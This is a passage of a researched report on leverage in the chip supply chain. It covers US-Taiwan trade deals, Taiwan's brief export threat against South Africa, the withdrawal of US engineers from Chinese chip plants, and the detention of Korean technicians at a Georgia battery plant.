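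Reports differed on what the US Commerce Secretary had requested. Malay Mail's *Taiwan will not agree to 50-50 chip production deal with US* (2025) described a request for half of all semiconductor production, while Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025) described a smaller request, for enough production to cover half of American demand. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, rejected the idea on 1 October and said the latest talks had not covered it. Taiwan instead offered its experience in running science parks, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan opposes Commerce Secretary's chip split arrangement* (2025).

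That offer became part of the memorandum the two sides signed on 15 January 2026. The official terms are in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The two sides would also set up industrial parks in the United States. In return, the United States would cap its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent. The memorandum set no deadline for the $250 billion, according to Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency.

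Chips were treated separately under Section 232, an American law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. A Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of these tariffs during the approved construction period. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. The owner of a plant able to process 100,000 wafers a year could thus import the equivalent of 250,000 during construction and 150,000 afterwards. If the company then used its full allowance and sold all the new plant's output in the United States, 40 percent of its tariff-free supply there would be American-made.

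In January, Lutnick said he wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. In an interview broadcast on 8 February, Cheng said she had told the Americans that this was impossible, because the industry had grown up over decades and could not simply relocate. Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026) quotes her as saying that capacity in Taiwan "will only continue to grow", while the companies would also expand in America.

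She also said the most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan. The government can legally insist on this because it limits how advanced Taiwanese companies' production technology abroad can be. Diamond and colleagues cite TSMC's plant in Nanjing as an example. But under Cheng's stated principle, the newest processes must run first in Taiwan and can move abroad later. TSMC is already bringing its 2-nanometre process to Arizona a year earlier than planned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The policy keeps Taiwan's plants ahead, but their lead could shrink.

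A fuller trade agreement followed in February 2026. The two governments have no diplomatic relations, so their de facto embassies, AIT for the United States and TECRO for Taiwan, concluded it. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says Taiwan would remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers. Taiwan also planned to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil by 2029, along with aircraft and power equipment. Taiwan's legislature had to review the agreement before it could take effect.

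The security section of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* puts nearly all the duties on Taiwan. Taiwan must align its export controls with American ones, including the foreign direct product rule, and prevent its companies from filling orders that American controls forbid. It "resolves" to spend more than three percent of national income on defence. If it signs a new free trade agreement with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the United States may end the deal and reimpose the tariff. Neither of the two American fact sheets mentions a commitment to defend Taiwan.

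The US Supreme Court struck down the earlier global tariffs in February 2026, which removed the legal basis for part of what Taiwan had bargained over. Taiwanese investment in the United States grew anyway. In July, the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) announced that TSMC would raise its American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion and build 12 facilities. Taiwan's Cabinet repeated the next day that TSMC's most advanced technology would remain in Taiwan.

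Washington has since been rebuilding its tariffs under other laws. Late in November it proposed new rates for 14 trading partners, including 15 percent for Taiwan. ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026) reported that Cheng said this put Taiwan level with Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the EU, and that the final rate would not be known until early 2027. The broader tariffs on chips were still to come. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reported that Taiwan's government says it has already secured a zero rate within the quotas and at most 15 percent above them.

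Taiwan is the world's most important chipmaking country, but it got the same general tariff as several allies that matter less to the AI supply chain. It got better terms for chips and other technology, which make up over 70 percent of its exports to the United States, and those terms also help the American companies that buy these products. Its clearest success was refusing the 50 and 40 percent targets and still getting a deal.

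The United States had little choice about relying on Taiwan for some of its chips. Dan Kim was chief economist of the American office that distributed $39 billion in chip subsidies under a 2022 law. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, he recalls security officials asking whether the money could end the country's reliance on China and Taiwan. He told them it could not, and that even $3 trillion might not be enough. He adds that advanced processors, unlike memory chips, are not standardised goods that buyers can get from any of several manufacturers.

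Taiwan's refusals show that being hard to replace can protect a government from demands to give up its industry. They are weak evidence that such a government could make demands about how Americans govern themselves. Cheng never threatened to withhold a shipment, and the more investment in the United States she agreed to, the weaker such a threat would be in later years.

### The restriction on South Africa

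Taiwan has threatened to restrict chip exports to South Africa, whose government does not protect Taiwan. South Africa recognises Beijing but had long let Taiwan keep a representative office in Pretoria, the capital. It then downgraded and renamed the office and tried to make it move to Johannesburg. Taiwan believed South Africa was acting under Chinese pressure.

On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's economics ministry announced that 47 products, including chips, would need its approval before export to South Africa. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called it the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China. The ministry cited national and public security, though the dispute was about the status and location of Taiwan's office in South Africa.

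By Thursday the government had suspended the plan. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025) reported that the foreign ministry had asked for this because South Africa had agreed to discuss the office. The restrictions never took effect, though some early reports said Taiwan had already imposed them. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the economics ministry had to publish its notice in the Cabinet's online gazette two months before the restrictions could start, but it had posted the notice only on its own bulletin system. The restrictions would have started in late November at the earliest.

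South Africa agreed to talks within two days of the threat, before Taiwan had withheld any chips. The simplest interpretation is that the threat worked. But South Africa offered only to discuss its demand that the office move, not to drop it, and it might have done so without the threat.

The threat also appears to have made Taiwan's own government uncomfortable. African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) cites reported concern that political interference in the chip market could damage confidence in TSMC. TSMC manufactures other companies' designs, and a customer in Germany or Japan would reasonably wonder whether its orders depended on its government's relations with Taiwan. South Africa could do little to punish Taiwan directly, so the main risk of using chips against it would have been the reaction of much larger customers elsewhere.

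The episode also shows that such a measure might work slowly. If it required two months' notice, it would come too late to counter a military coup, but not a gradual takeover.

Taiwan has had more success using its chip industry to win support from other countries. After Lithuania let it open an office under the name "Taiwan", China blocked imports from Lithuania, and Taiwan announced a $200 million investment plan that included cooperation on semiconductors. During the pandemic, while China was pressing Western companies to limit vaccine supplies to Taiwan, there was talk of trading chips for vaccines. In the end, TSMC, the electronics maker Foxconn and a charity bought 15 million doses and donated them.

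All these cases concerned Taiwan's own standing or needs. Taiwan did not object to how South Africa treated its courts or its protesters, and it did not ask Lithuania to change anything at home. TSMC stopped supplying Russia in 2022 after Russia invaded another country.

China's crackdown in Hong Kong in 2020 made the Taiwanese fear the same treatment and strengthened public suspicion of Beijing. Yet in the first quarter of 2021, chips made up over half of Taiwan's exports to China, according to Diamond and colleagues. Taiwan's government at the time wanted to depend less on the Chinese market and to keep its technology out of Chinese hands, but it did not make chip sales conditional on how Beijing treated Hong Kong. This is only moderately strong evidence about other buyers, because cutting off China would have been unusually costly and dangerous for Taiwan.

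### What the law leaves to firms and engineers

Taiwan's laws on chip workers aim to stop them from helping China. Passing on trade secrets in what the law calls national core technologies can bring up to 12 years in prison. By 2023 the authorities had prosecuted 40 cases of illegal recruitment by Chinese companies and raided firms operating without permission in Taiwan's science parks. The government had also proposed requiring employees of chip companies that receive state support, as most do, to get permission to travel to China. Some companies objected that their own secrecy rules were a better safeguard.

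These rules restrict what an engineer can disclose, but he would not break the espionage law by quitting TSMC to avoid making chips for an abusive government. Publicly explaining his refusal would be riskier because he might have to reveal a customer's confidential orders. He would also have trouble identifying the final user because, according to UDN, Taiwanese chipmakers sell mainly to assembly plants.

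Engineers would have more influence if they acted together, and the February trade agreement may eventually make that easier. Within five years of its entry into force, Taiwan must change its laws to protect freedom of association, including by lowering the minimum membership for company unions and setting "appropriate voting thresholds" for strikes. American negotiators were presumably thinking about unfair competition from countries with weak labour rights. They may still have made it easier for the people who build America's AI chips to stop work. (Taiwanese staff posted to Arizona are under American law.)

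Companies have less freedom than individuals in some respects. They cannot decide alone to move their newest processes abroad, and the government screens their foreign investments. But Diamond and colleagues also note that the Taiwanese state has limited influence over the business decisions of a company as large as TSMC. The state can forbid certain exports, but it mostly has to use incentives to steer investment and sales towards the countries it prefers.

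The trade agreement would give Taiwan's government more power over exports. Taiwan must introduce catch-all controls, which would let officials stop goods for national security reasons beyond weapons of mass destruction, even if the goods are on no control list. It must also extend its controls to intangible technology, which usually includes technical know-how.

In October 2026, economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its controlled list, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Sending restricted hardware to China was not yet a crime under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, but the change would make it one. Kung gave no starting date and said some of the controls would correspond to American ones because of commitments in the trade agreement.

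A future Taiwanese government could in principle use its broader powers against any buyer, and the South African case suggests that it would need little security justification. For now, though, Taiwan is building these controls to match an American system, and they are meant for buyers that the US government wants to cut off.

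## American and Dutch engineers withdrawn from Chinese chip plants

The controls Taiwan is building would stop goods before they leave the island. In October 2022 the United States went further against China by barring Americans from working on machines that Chinese chipmakers had already installed. American engineers left within days. ASML also took its American staff off Chinese work, though its Dutch and Chinese engineers largely carried on. The case gives some idea of what skilled people can withhold once a buyer has the equipment.

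### What the engineers do

A chip plant runs around the clock, and a stopped machine quickly costs its owner money, so equipment makers station full-time staff in their customers' plants. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes their work as preventive maintenance, calibration and constant replacement of parts. For example, when the laser in a DUV machine wears out, an ASML engineer has to fit a new one from Cymer or the Japanese supplier Gigaphoton. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, presumably meaning larger services rather than daily adjustments.

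Much of the skill comes only with practice because the tolerances are so small. A DUV machine has to time its light pulses to within a few trillionths of a second. It must also keep the wafer and the pattern aligned to within a few nanometres while both move at great speed, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress by McGuire (2025), a former White House official who worked on export controls. A repair manual can't describe every way the machine might drift out of adjustment, so engineers learn to recognise faults from experience.

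TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* points out that, besides experienced engineers, advanced machines need precision parts, the maker's own software and the right production settings, which outside repairers may struggle to supply. An engineer who leaves ASML keeps his experience but loses access to the software and parts, so the company can withhold more than its workers can.

ASML controls EUV machines even more closely. In a document it circulated in Washington in 2026, it counted 314 in operation around the world and 26 decommissioned. According to Hindustan Times' *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*, ASML said it could automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or lost connection, and that customers could not move a machine without its help. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that ASML's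 engineers also handle the components it ships to customers' plants. A chipmaker that owns an EUV machine may therefore be unable to repair it alone or run it in secret.

Engineers in a plant also see what the customer is doing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes American export rules, once received a warning that Chinese plants might resell equipment to military producers. Its reply, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), mentioned that exporters typically have staff on site. A government that orders those staff to leave loses some of its knowledge of the plant.

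### The rule of October 2022

Export controls normally apply to goods and technology, but the rule the Bureau issued on 7 October 2022 also applied to people. It required "US persons" to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese chip plant, even if the equipment was foreign and otherwise outside American export law. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies.

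The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2022) summarised which plants the rule covered:

- plants making logic chips, such as processors, with three-dimensional transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer
- plants making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or finer
- plants making NAND, the memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more

Without a licence, Americans could not ship equipment to these plants, help others to ship it, or service it.

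The Bureau built the rule on older American restrictions, which barred US persons from helping certain foreign countries with missiles and with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online text of the rule, the Bureau gave notice that work on advanced Chinese chips could support such weapons. One commenter told the Bureau that no American ally had said anything similar to its own citizens.

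ASML acted before it knew which plants the rule covered. Its American managers told US employees, including green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States, to stop serving any customer in China until further notice, according to eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*. Koc (2022) reported that ASML's spokeswoman called this a precaution while the company assessed the rule. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the leading American equipment makers, pulled employees out of China's top memory chipmaker, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). That company was YMTC, which makes NAND in Wuhan. McGuire says American firms stopped all maintenance at advanced Chinese plants, including remote support.

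The withdrawal was expensive for the suppliers. Whalen reports in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that Applied Materials expected the new American controls to cost it about $400 million in sales in one quarter. ASML expected them to indirectly affect about 5 percent of its order backlog.

The rule also covered the DRAM maker CXMT and the advanced lines of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Several companies asked the Bureau for a complete list of plants, but it never published one. Each supplier had to investigate its own customers, and commenters complained that two suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same plant.

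The rule left an individual engineer very little to decide, whether he hated Chinese surveillance or wanted to stay with his customers in Wuhan. The Bureau later advised US persons at multinational companies that they could comply by "simply excluding themselves" from the restricted work, or by obtaining a licence. It applies a presumption of denial to most applications from people who want to help these plants. The rule covered managers who authorised a shipment but exempted clerical staff who carried out the decision.

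A year later, in late 2023, Washington relaxed the rule to exempt individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake. The Bureau said it didn't want to undermine Americans' ability to work for such firms. An American at ASML can now service a machine in an advanced Chinese plant without a licence under this rule, but would need one to do the same job for a Chinese employer. The exemption does not help Lam or KLA, because it covers only individuals and the companies are themselves US persons.

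### The engineers who stayed

ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron have continued to work in China's most advanced plants, including those of SMIC and Huawei. McGuire gives the example of SMIC South, which has China's largest production line for 7-nanometre chips. It lost all American technology but still had a second source of engineers, and machines and maintenance from US allies helped it expand and improve its yield, the share of chips that work.

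American officials have tried repeatedly to remove that second source. In April 2024 they reportedly wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from repairing advanced machines it had sold to China (Lim, 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). By August the Dutch government reportedly planned to let some of ASML's maintenance and spare-parts licences lapse at the end of the year. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, adds that Washington had threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan refused.

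That plan did not lead to a general ban on servicing. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allies largely did not restrict it. The Dutch government was still allowing it the following April, according to van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. The Trump administration first threatened to cut ASML off from China completely, then narrowed its demands mainly to maintenance. Talks over those demands had produced nothing substantial by June 2026, and Congress took up the question in the MATCH Act.

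### What a full servicing ban would do

The most specific public estimate is that yields in Chinese plants would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. IO+ published it in November 2026 without naming an engineer, company or study as the source. ChinaTalk attributes a more drastic estimate, that the machines would be inoperable within a year, only to "some experts". Neither gives a method that anyone could check. The predicted outcomes are also quite different, because a plant with falling yields would still make chips, though fewer and more expensive ones, whereas inoperable machines would stop production.

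The 12-to-18-month figure is plausible. If DUV machines need servicing every six months, as the American Enterprise Institute says, a machine would miss two or three services in that time. YMTC's experience also partly fits the figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*, foreign equipment makers completely stopped servicing its Wuhan plant, and its progress began to falter in the second half of 2023. That was roughly a year after the American engineers left.

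But YMTC had lost access to new American machines at the same time, and Tom's Hardware gives the company's inability to add capacity as a primary reason for the slowdown. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reported more defects and lower yields in YMTC's latest chips, but those were made with Chinese equipment. The cause may have been unfamiliar new machines rather than poorly maintained old ones.

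YMTC has since recovered and is building a third plant in Wuhan, where it hopes to start production in 2027. Three people told Nikkei Asia that the company had largely overcome the controls by finding ways to use less advanced machines, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. This expansion suggests that the engineers' departure did no lasting damage.

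A wider ban would also withdraw fewer people than it seems. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and that equipment makers often use local subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, these engineers would stay, and Chinese plants could hire them at higher salaries. Only the specialists whom ASML sends from the Netherlands and elsewhere would go home.

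Parts would be a bigger problem. Plants can stockpile some, and unauthorised dealers already sell copies based on leaked designs. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might replace the light sources. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are good enough to take over from foreign ones, though they may be slower and too few at first. ChinaTalk says there is no such substitute for ASML's lithography machines, and suggests that losing them could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. McGuire also thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, though he said so while urging Congress to support a ban.

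This evidence suggests that a full ban would reduce China's advanced output within a year or two, provided it stopped parts and software as well as visits. Nobody has shown how large the reduction would be. A ban would also hurt buyers elsewhere. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would raise memory prices for American data-centre companies.

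### How China prepared

Chinese companies had time to prepare and used much of it to buy machines. According to McGuire, they bought 90 DUV immersion machines from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to keep expanding for three years.

SMIC makes advanced chips on such machines through multi-patterning, which exposes the most critical layers two, three or four times to print finer features than a single exposure could. It was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without any EUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as one in five of the chips it produces are usable.

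The institute calculates that one DUV machine could expose wafers 2.4 million times a year, and that the machines China bought in 2024 could support several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips. This is an upper limit, because at the institute's lower figure of 275 wafers an hour, a machine reaches 2.4 million only if it never stops. Field engineers are responsible for keeping stoppages short. The institute is still almost certain that China can print the 1.6 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) that Huawei wanted for 2026.

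These numbers are still small compared with foreign production. The institute puts China's output at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led industry. McGuire says China's best AI chip has about a fifth of the processing power of the best American one, and that the companies' published plans imply this share will fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027. Some of that gap comes from controls on machines and chips rather than from the missing engineers.

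China has also been replacing foreign equipment and software. YMTC now relies on Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC, Naura and Piotech for more of its production. In December 2024 Washington restricted software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers reportedly kept writing their own. SMIC has tested a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Chinese start-up, according to TrendForce, citing the Financial Times. In late July 2026 The Information reported that an unnamed Chinese company had started making an immersion DUV machine, according to Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026). Matching ASML's speed and precision is much harder than making such a machine, but China would need ASML's engineers less if its own machines worked.

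China turned to former ASML engineers to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025, according to The Economist, that a team of them had completed a prototype in early 2025 and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had not produced a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but most industry experts think a fully functional machine could take a decade.

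ASML can recall an employee from a Chinese plant, but it says it cannot control where former employees work. Confidentiality agreements still bind them, and the company has won some legal cases over stolen trade secrets. But if the Reuters report is right, the unwritten knowledge that makes engineers worth withdrawing is also a reason to recruit them. A government facing a cut-off needs to recruit only enough of them to teach the others.

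### The alleged EUV machine

In 2026 the US government raised the possibility that China had obtained one of ASML's own EUV machines. Lutnick told the company's executives of his concern in a series of meetings, including one in April. ASML responded with the document that gave a count of its machines and showed none in China.

American officials then told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had sent China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that could go inside them. They would not show the evidence or say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine. ASML denied shipping a machine or any part specially designed for one. Sjoerdsma said on 2 July that the Dutch government was not investigating.

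ASML's denial relies on its own records, so it isn't independent proof, but it is more convincing than an accusation whose evidence remains secret. Many industry experts told The Economist that the shipment of an entire machine was highly unlikely, though some thought related parts could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. A stolen machine would also need constant upkeep by people who knew it well. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen might manage some of that upkeep, and they could learn a lot even from a machine that didn't work.

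### What Washington wanted to change

The Bureau said it imposed the October 2022 controls to restrict China's military modernisation and degrade the country's ability to violate human rights. The American government openly connected the supply of chip technology to how another government treats its own people, which the Dutch and Taiwanese governments did not do in their disputes.

It did not, however, offer to restore the supply if that treatment improved. The rule lists factors that officials consider when deciding whether to license an American to work on advanced Chinese chips, including the level of technology, the customers, compliance plans and existing contracts. Human rights are not on the list, so releasing political prisoners would not obviously have brought the engineers back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible"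 in advanced chips, and the controls would serve that purpose whether or not Beijing changed its conduct.

Weaker technology might still have made repression harder, and the Bureau listed high-tech surveillance among the uses of advanced chips. But it left Chinese plants free to make older, "mature" chips, which are presumably good enough for many cameras and police databases. China made 34 percent of the world's mature chips in 2023, and McGuire cites a projection of 47 percent by 2027. The Trump administration later agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 AI processors, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of denying the Chinese state advanced computing.

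There is no sign that the engineers' departure weakened the Communist Party's hold on power. Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader the same month, though his predecessor had left after two. The withdrawal was not a response to his third term. Xi's position depended on party officials, soldiers and police, who could do their jobs without YMTC's newest memory chips.

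## Korean technicians arrested in Georgia in 2025

On 4 September 2025, American immigration agents raided an unfinished factory in Ellabell, Georgia, and detained 475 people, most of them South Koreans who had come to get its production lines working. Hyundai, the carmaker, and LG Energy Solution, a battery company, were spending $4.3 billion on the plant, which was to make batteries for electric cars, not chips. American engineers could fly home when Washington barred them from working on advanced Chinese chips, but foreign specialists can face arrest by the same government that needs their skills.

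Chip companies have the same staffing problem when they build abroad. Engineers have to install specialised machines and adjust them until the products are good enough to sell, and most people who have done this before work in the company's home country. TSMC's first Arizona plant relied mainly on engineers sent from Taiwan when it began mass production in 2024, according to World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈* (2026). In Georgia, local workers did most of the ordinary construction. *Visa clash overshadows Korean role in building American factories, creating new jobs* (Kan, Byun and Lim, 2025) cites an industry official who said that using less skilled local workers to set up the production lines would have risked poor quality. The companies were also in a hurry because American tax credits for battery plants came with deadlines.

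### The workers and their visas

The detainees included 317 Koreans. Kan and colleagues report that 47 worked for LG Energy Solution and the rest for partner companies and subcontractors. *Over 300 Korean workers take legal action against US gov't* (Han, 2026) reports that the agents' search warrant named only four people, none of them among the detained Koreans.

Many of the Koreans had B-1 visas, which are for business visitors. KRGV, a Texas television station, says B-1 visitors can stay for up to six months while an employer at home pays them. They may supervise construction but not build, and they may install equipment if a contract provides for it. Others had come under ESTA, an online visa waiver that gives roughly the same rights for up to 90 days. Value the Markets' *South Korean workers return home after days in detention* reports that South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, said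 most of the Koreans had ESTAs, but Deccan Chronicle's *US Confirms Rules on Korean Firms' Use of B-1 Visa* says most had B-1 visas.

Whether a technician had broken the law could depend on what he was doing that day and what his contract said. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which led the raid, said the people it arrested were working in violation of their visas or status, CBS News (2025) reported. A lawyer for four of the Koreans told the Milwaukee Independent that many were doing work the B-1 visa allows. Lawmakers in Seoul conceded that some may have overstepped the limits.

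Korean companies had tried to get better visas. The E-2 lets people work in a business that foreigners have invested in and stay for up to five years. A Seoul immigration lawyer told Kan and colleagues that American officials approved over 95 percent of his firm's applications until mid-2024, and then only one or two in ten. He blamed a change of policy at the US embassy, particularly towards engineers who worked for subcontractors. The change began under President Biden, so an administration hostile to immigration was not solely responsible. The H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, was little help, because the United States issues 85,000 a year and only about 2,000 go to Koreans, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Foreign Minister Heads to U.S. Today... Korea-U.S. Visa Reform Unavoidable*.

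Companies resorted to short-term visas, a practice that earlier American administrations had mostly tolerated. This left the workers vulnerable, because the US government could start enforcing a stricter reading of the rules without a new law.

### How the Koreans got home

PolitiFact (2025), citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that the detainees at first faced a choice between deportation with a five-year ban on returning and a trial that would keep them in detention for months. Cho flew to Washington to negotiate with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Brumback and Kim (2025) report in *More than 300 South Korean workers nabbed in immigration raid fly home* that the South Korean side strongly opposed handcuffing the detainees for the bus ride to the airport, and that the two governments also debated whether to call the departure voluntary or a deportation.

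American officials had begun returning the workers' belongings when the White House halted the process. A Korean foreign ministry official said President Trump wanted to know whether the Koreans should stay, continue their work and help train Americans. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said each worker could choose. Only one, who had relatives in the United States, stayed. The offer delayed the flight home by a day, according to *Trump offered to let detained Korean workers stay in US*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

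The other 316 Koreans left on a chartered plane on 11 September, without handcuffs. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *316 Korean Nationals to Arrive in Korea on September 12* (2025) reports that 14 Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian employees of Korean companies flew with them. On 14 September Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, expressed regret in Seoul. He said the workers would face no disadvantage if they tried to return, according to the Korean ministry's account in Fortune (2025).

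American Community Media's *One Hundred Fifty Hyundai, LG Workers Still in ICE Detention in Georgia* reported that about 150 other people from the site were still in detention after the plane left. South Korea could send a plane and its foreign minister, and it won good terms for its citizens and a few of their colleagues. The American authorities were still free to treat everyone else as before.

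### Whose leverage it was

The workers' refusal of Trump's offer can't explain why he intervened, because he made the offer first. He seems to have already understood that the factory needed them. In a Fox News interview that November, he called making batteries "very complicated" and said South Korean engineers had done it all their lives, according to WSB-TV, an Atlanta station.

The workers withheld valuable labor by going home, though it would be a stretch to call this a strike. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected the raid to delay the plant by at least two to three months. But the workers had just spent a week in detention and had a free flight home, and they do not appear to have named any terms on which they would stay.

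Workers who had not been arrested also left. Reuters reported that Koreans were leaving LG Energy Solution's other American sites "in droves" because they were worried about their visas. The Korean press reported that work had nearly stopped at more than 20 other factory sites connected with Korean companies. It is hard to say how many people chose to leave and how many were ordered to by their employers. Still, fear led workers to leave sites that the agents had never visited, without a union or government organising it.

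The employers acted more cautiously. LG halted construction straight after the raid and told its subcontractors to make contingency plans and hire local people. But about two weeks later, Hyundai announced that it would invest a further $2.7 billion at the Georgia site. A company that has put billions into a factory can't easily move it, so the investment gives the host government leverage over the company as well as a reason to treat it well.

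Seoul had the most to bargain with because it had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and the two governments had not yet finalised the deal. President Lee warned that Korean companies would hesitate to make new investments until Washington improved its visa system. Trump wrote soon afterwards that he didn't want to frighten foreign investors away. His concern for investment best explains the terms Seoul obtained, though wanting to keep an ally happy may also have contributed.

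Seoul could use the $350 billion investment to argue for decent treatment of its workers, but Washington could also use the investment against Seoul if it was delayed. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods from 15 to 25 percent because South Korea's parliament had not yet passed the laws needed for the investment. *Bills in limbo* (Lee, 2026) describes how Korean officials hurried to reassure the Americans and parliament set up a special committee.

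### Visas, returns and legal claims since the raid

South Korea and the United States set up a working group on visas, which first met on 30 September 2025. At that meeting, American officials confirmed that Koreans could use B-1 visas to install, service and repair equipment bought abroad for investment projects. In December, the US embassy in Seoul opened a desk to help Korean investors with visas. In January 2026, American officials said they had added a category of "specialized trainers" to the B-1 rules, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, U.S. discuss joint fact sheet, visa cooperation* (2026).

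These steps clarified an existing visa rather than creating a new one. Since 2012, South Korea has sought its own visa category through the Partner with Korea Act, which would admit up to 15,000 Korean professionals a year. The bill was still pending in October 2026. By then Seoul had named a visa quota for shipyard workers among the conditions for its $150 billion investment in American shipbuilding, according to The Korea Times' *Korea seeks dedicated US visa quota for shipbuilding workers* (2026). A supplier government was openly making its help depend on how the United States treats people, but the condition covered only South Koreans.

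The technicians returned slowly. Bynum (2025) reported in mid-November that some had resumed their jobs. According to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Reissues Some Work Visas for South Korean Battery Plant Workers*, a former detainee said that the US government had restored about 180 B-1 visas and that at least 30 people were back at the plant. Three months after the raid, American Community Media's *Korean Workers Trickle Back into Georgia Following September ICE Raid* reported that about 50 Korean technicians had re-entered. Even if all of them were former detainees, they would be only about one in six of those who flew home.

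Some workers returned on the same visas they had held when ICE arrested them. This suggests either that the B-1 visa had always allowed at least some of their work or that the US government had decided to be lenient again. If it was leniency, the workers have reason to worry, because a later government could reverse the decision. Some of those who returned still fear another arrest, according to CBS News' *South Korean workers detained in Georgia Hyundai plant raid file claims* (2026).

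In September 2026 more than 300 of the Koreans began filing claims against nine federal agencies, which they must do before suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act. They say agents arrested them unlawfully without explanations or interpreters, shackled them, and made them sign documents they couldn't understand. Their lawyer hopes to file everyone's claim by the end of the year. A Colombian worker is suing separately for $2 million, alleging excessive force and wrongful detention, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Metaplant ICE raid* (2026).

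The legal claims are the one action the workers have clearly taken for themselves, and they are pursuing them without their employers. LG Energy Solution said the claims were individual decisions and it would not get involved. Hyundai said none of its employees were detained. The Korea Times' *LG, Hyundai distance themselves from workers' legal actions over Georgia raid* (2026) reports that, a year after the raid, prosecutors had charged nobody, including the companies ICE had suspected of employing people illegally. The workers could win compensation for lost work, confiscated belongings and psychological harm, but a win would not necessarily require the agencies to change how they treat future technicians.

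### Foreign staff at TSMC's Arizona plants

TSMC had more than 3,000 employees in Arizona by July 2026 and should have nearly 6,000 once three plants are running, according to World Journal. Those totals include local staff and people sent from Taiwan, so they don't show how many Taiwanese workers the plants still need.

TSMC is trying to reduce its need for foreign workers. Arizona already had chipmakers, including Intel, but World Journal says most local experience was in conventional chips rather than the advanced processes TSMC uses. TSMC began a small apprenticeship scheme in April 2024 and later extended it to technicians who look after the machines and the production process. They receive 18 to 24 months of paid training. Colleges have since added shorter courses, including one that lasts 11 weeks. Arizona State University expects its programme to train more than 100 equipment technicians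 by the end of 2026. World Journal says the existing training is still too small for the six plants TSMC plans.

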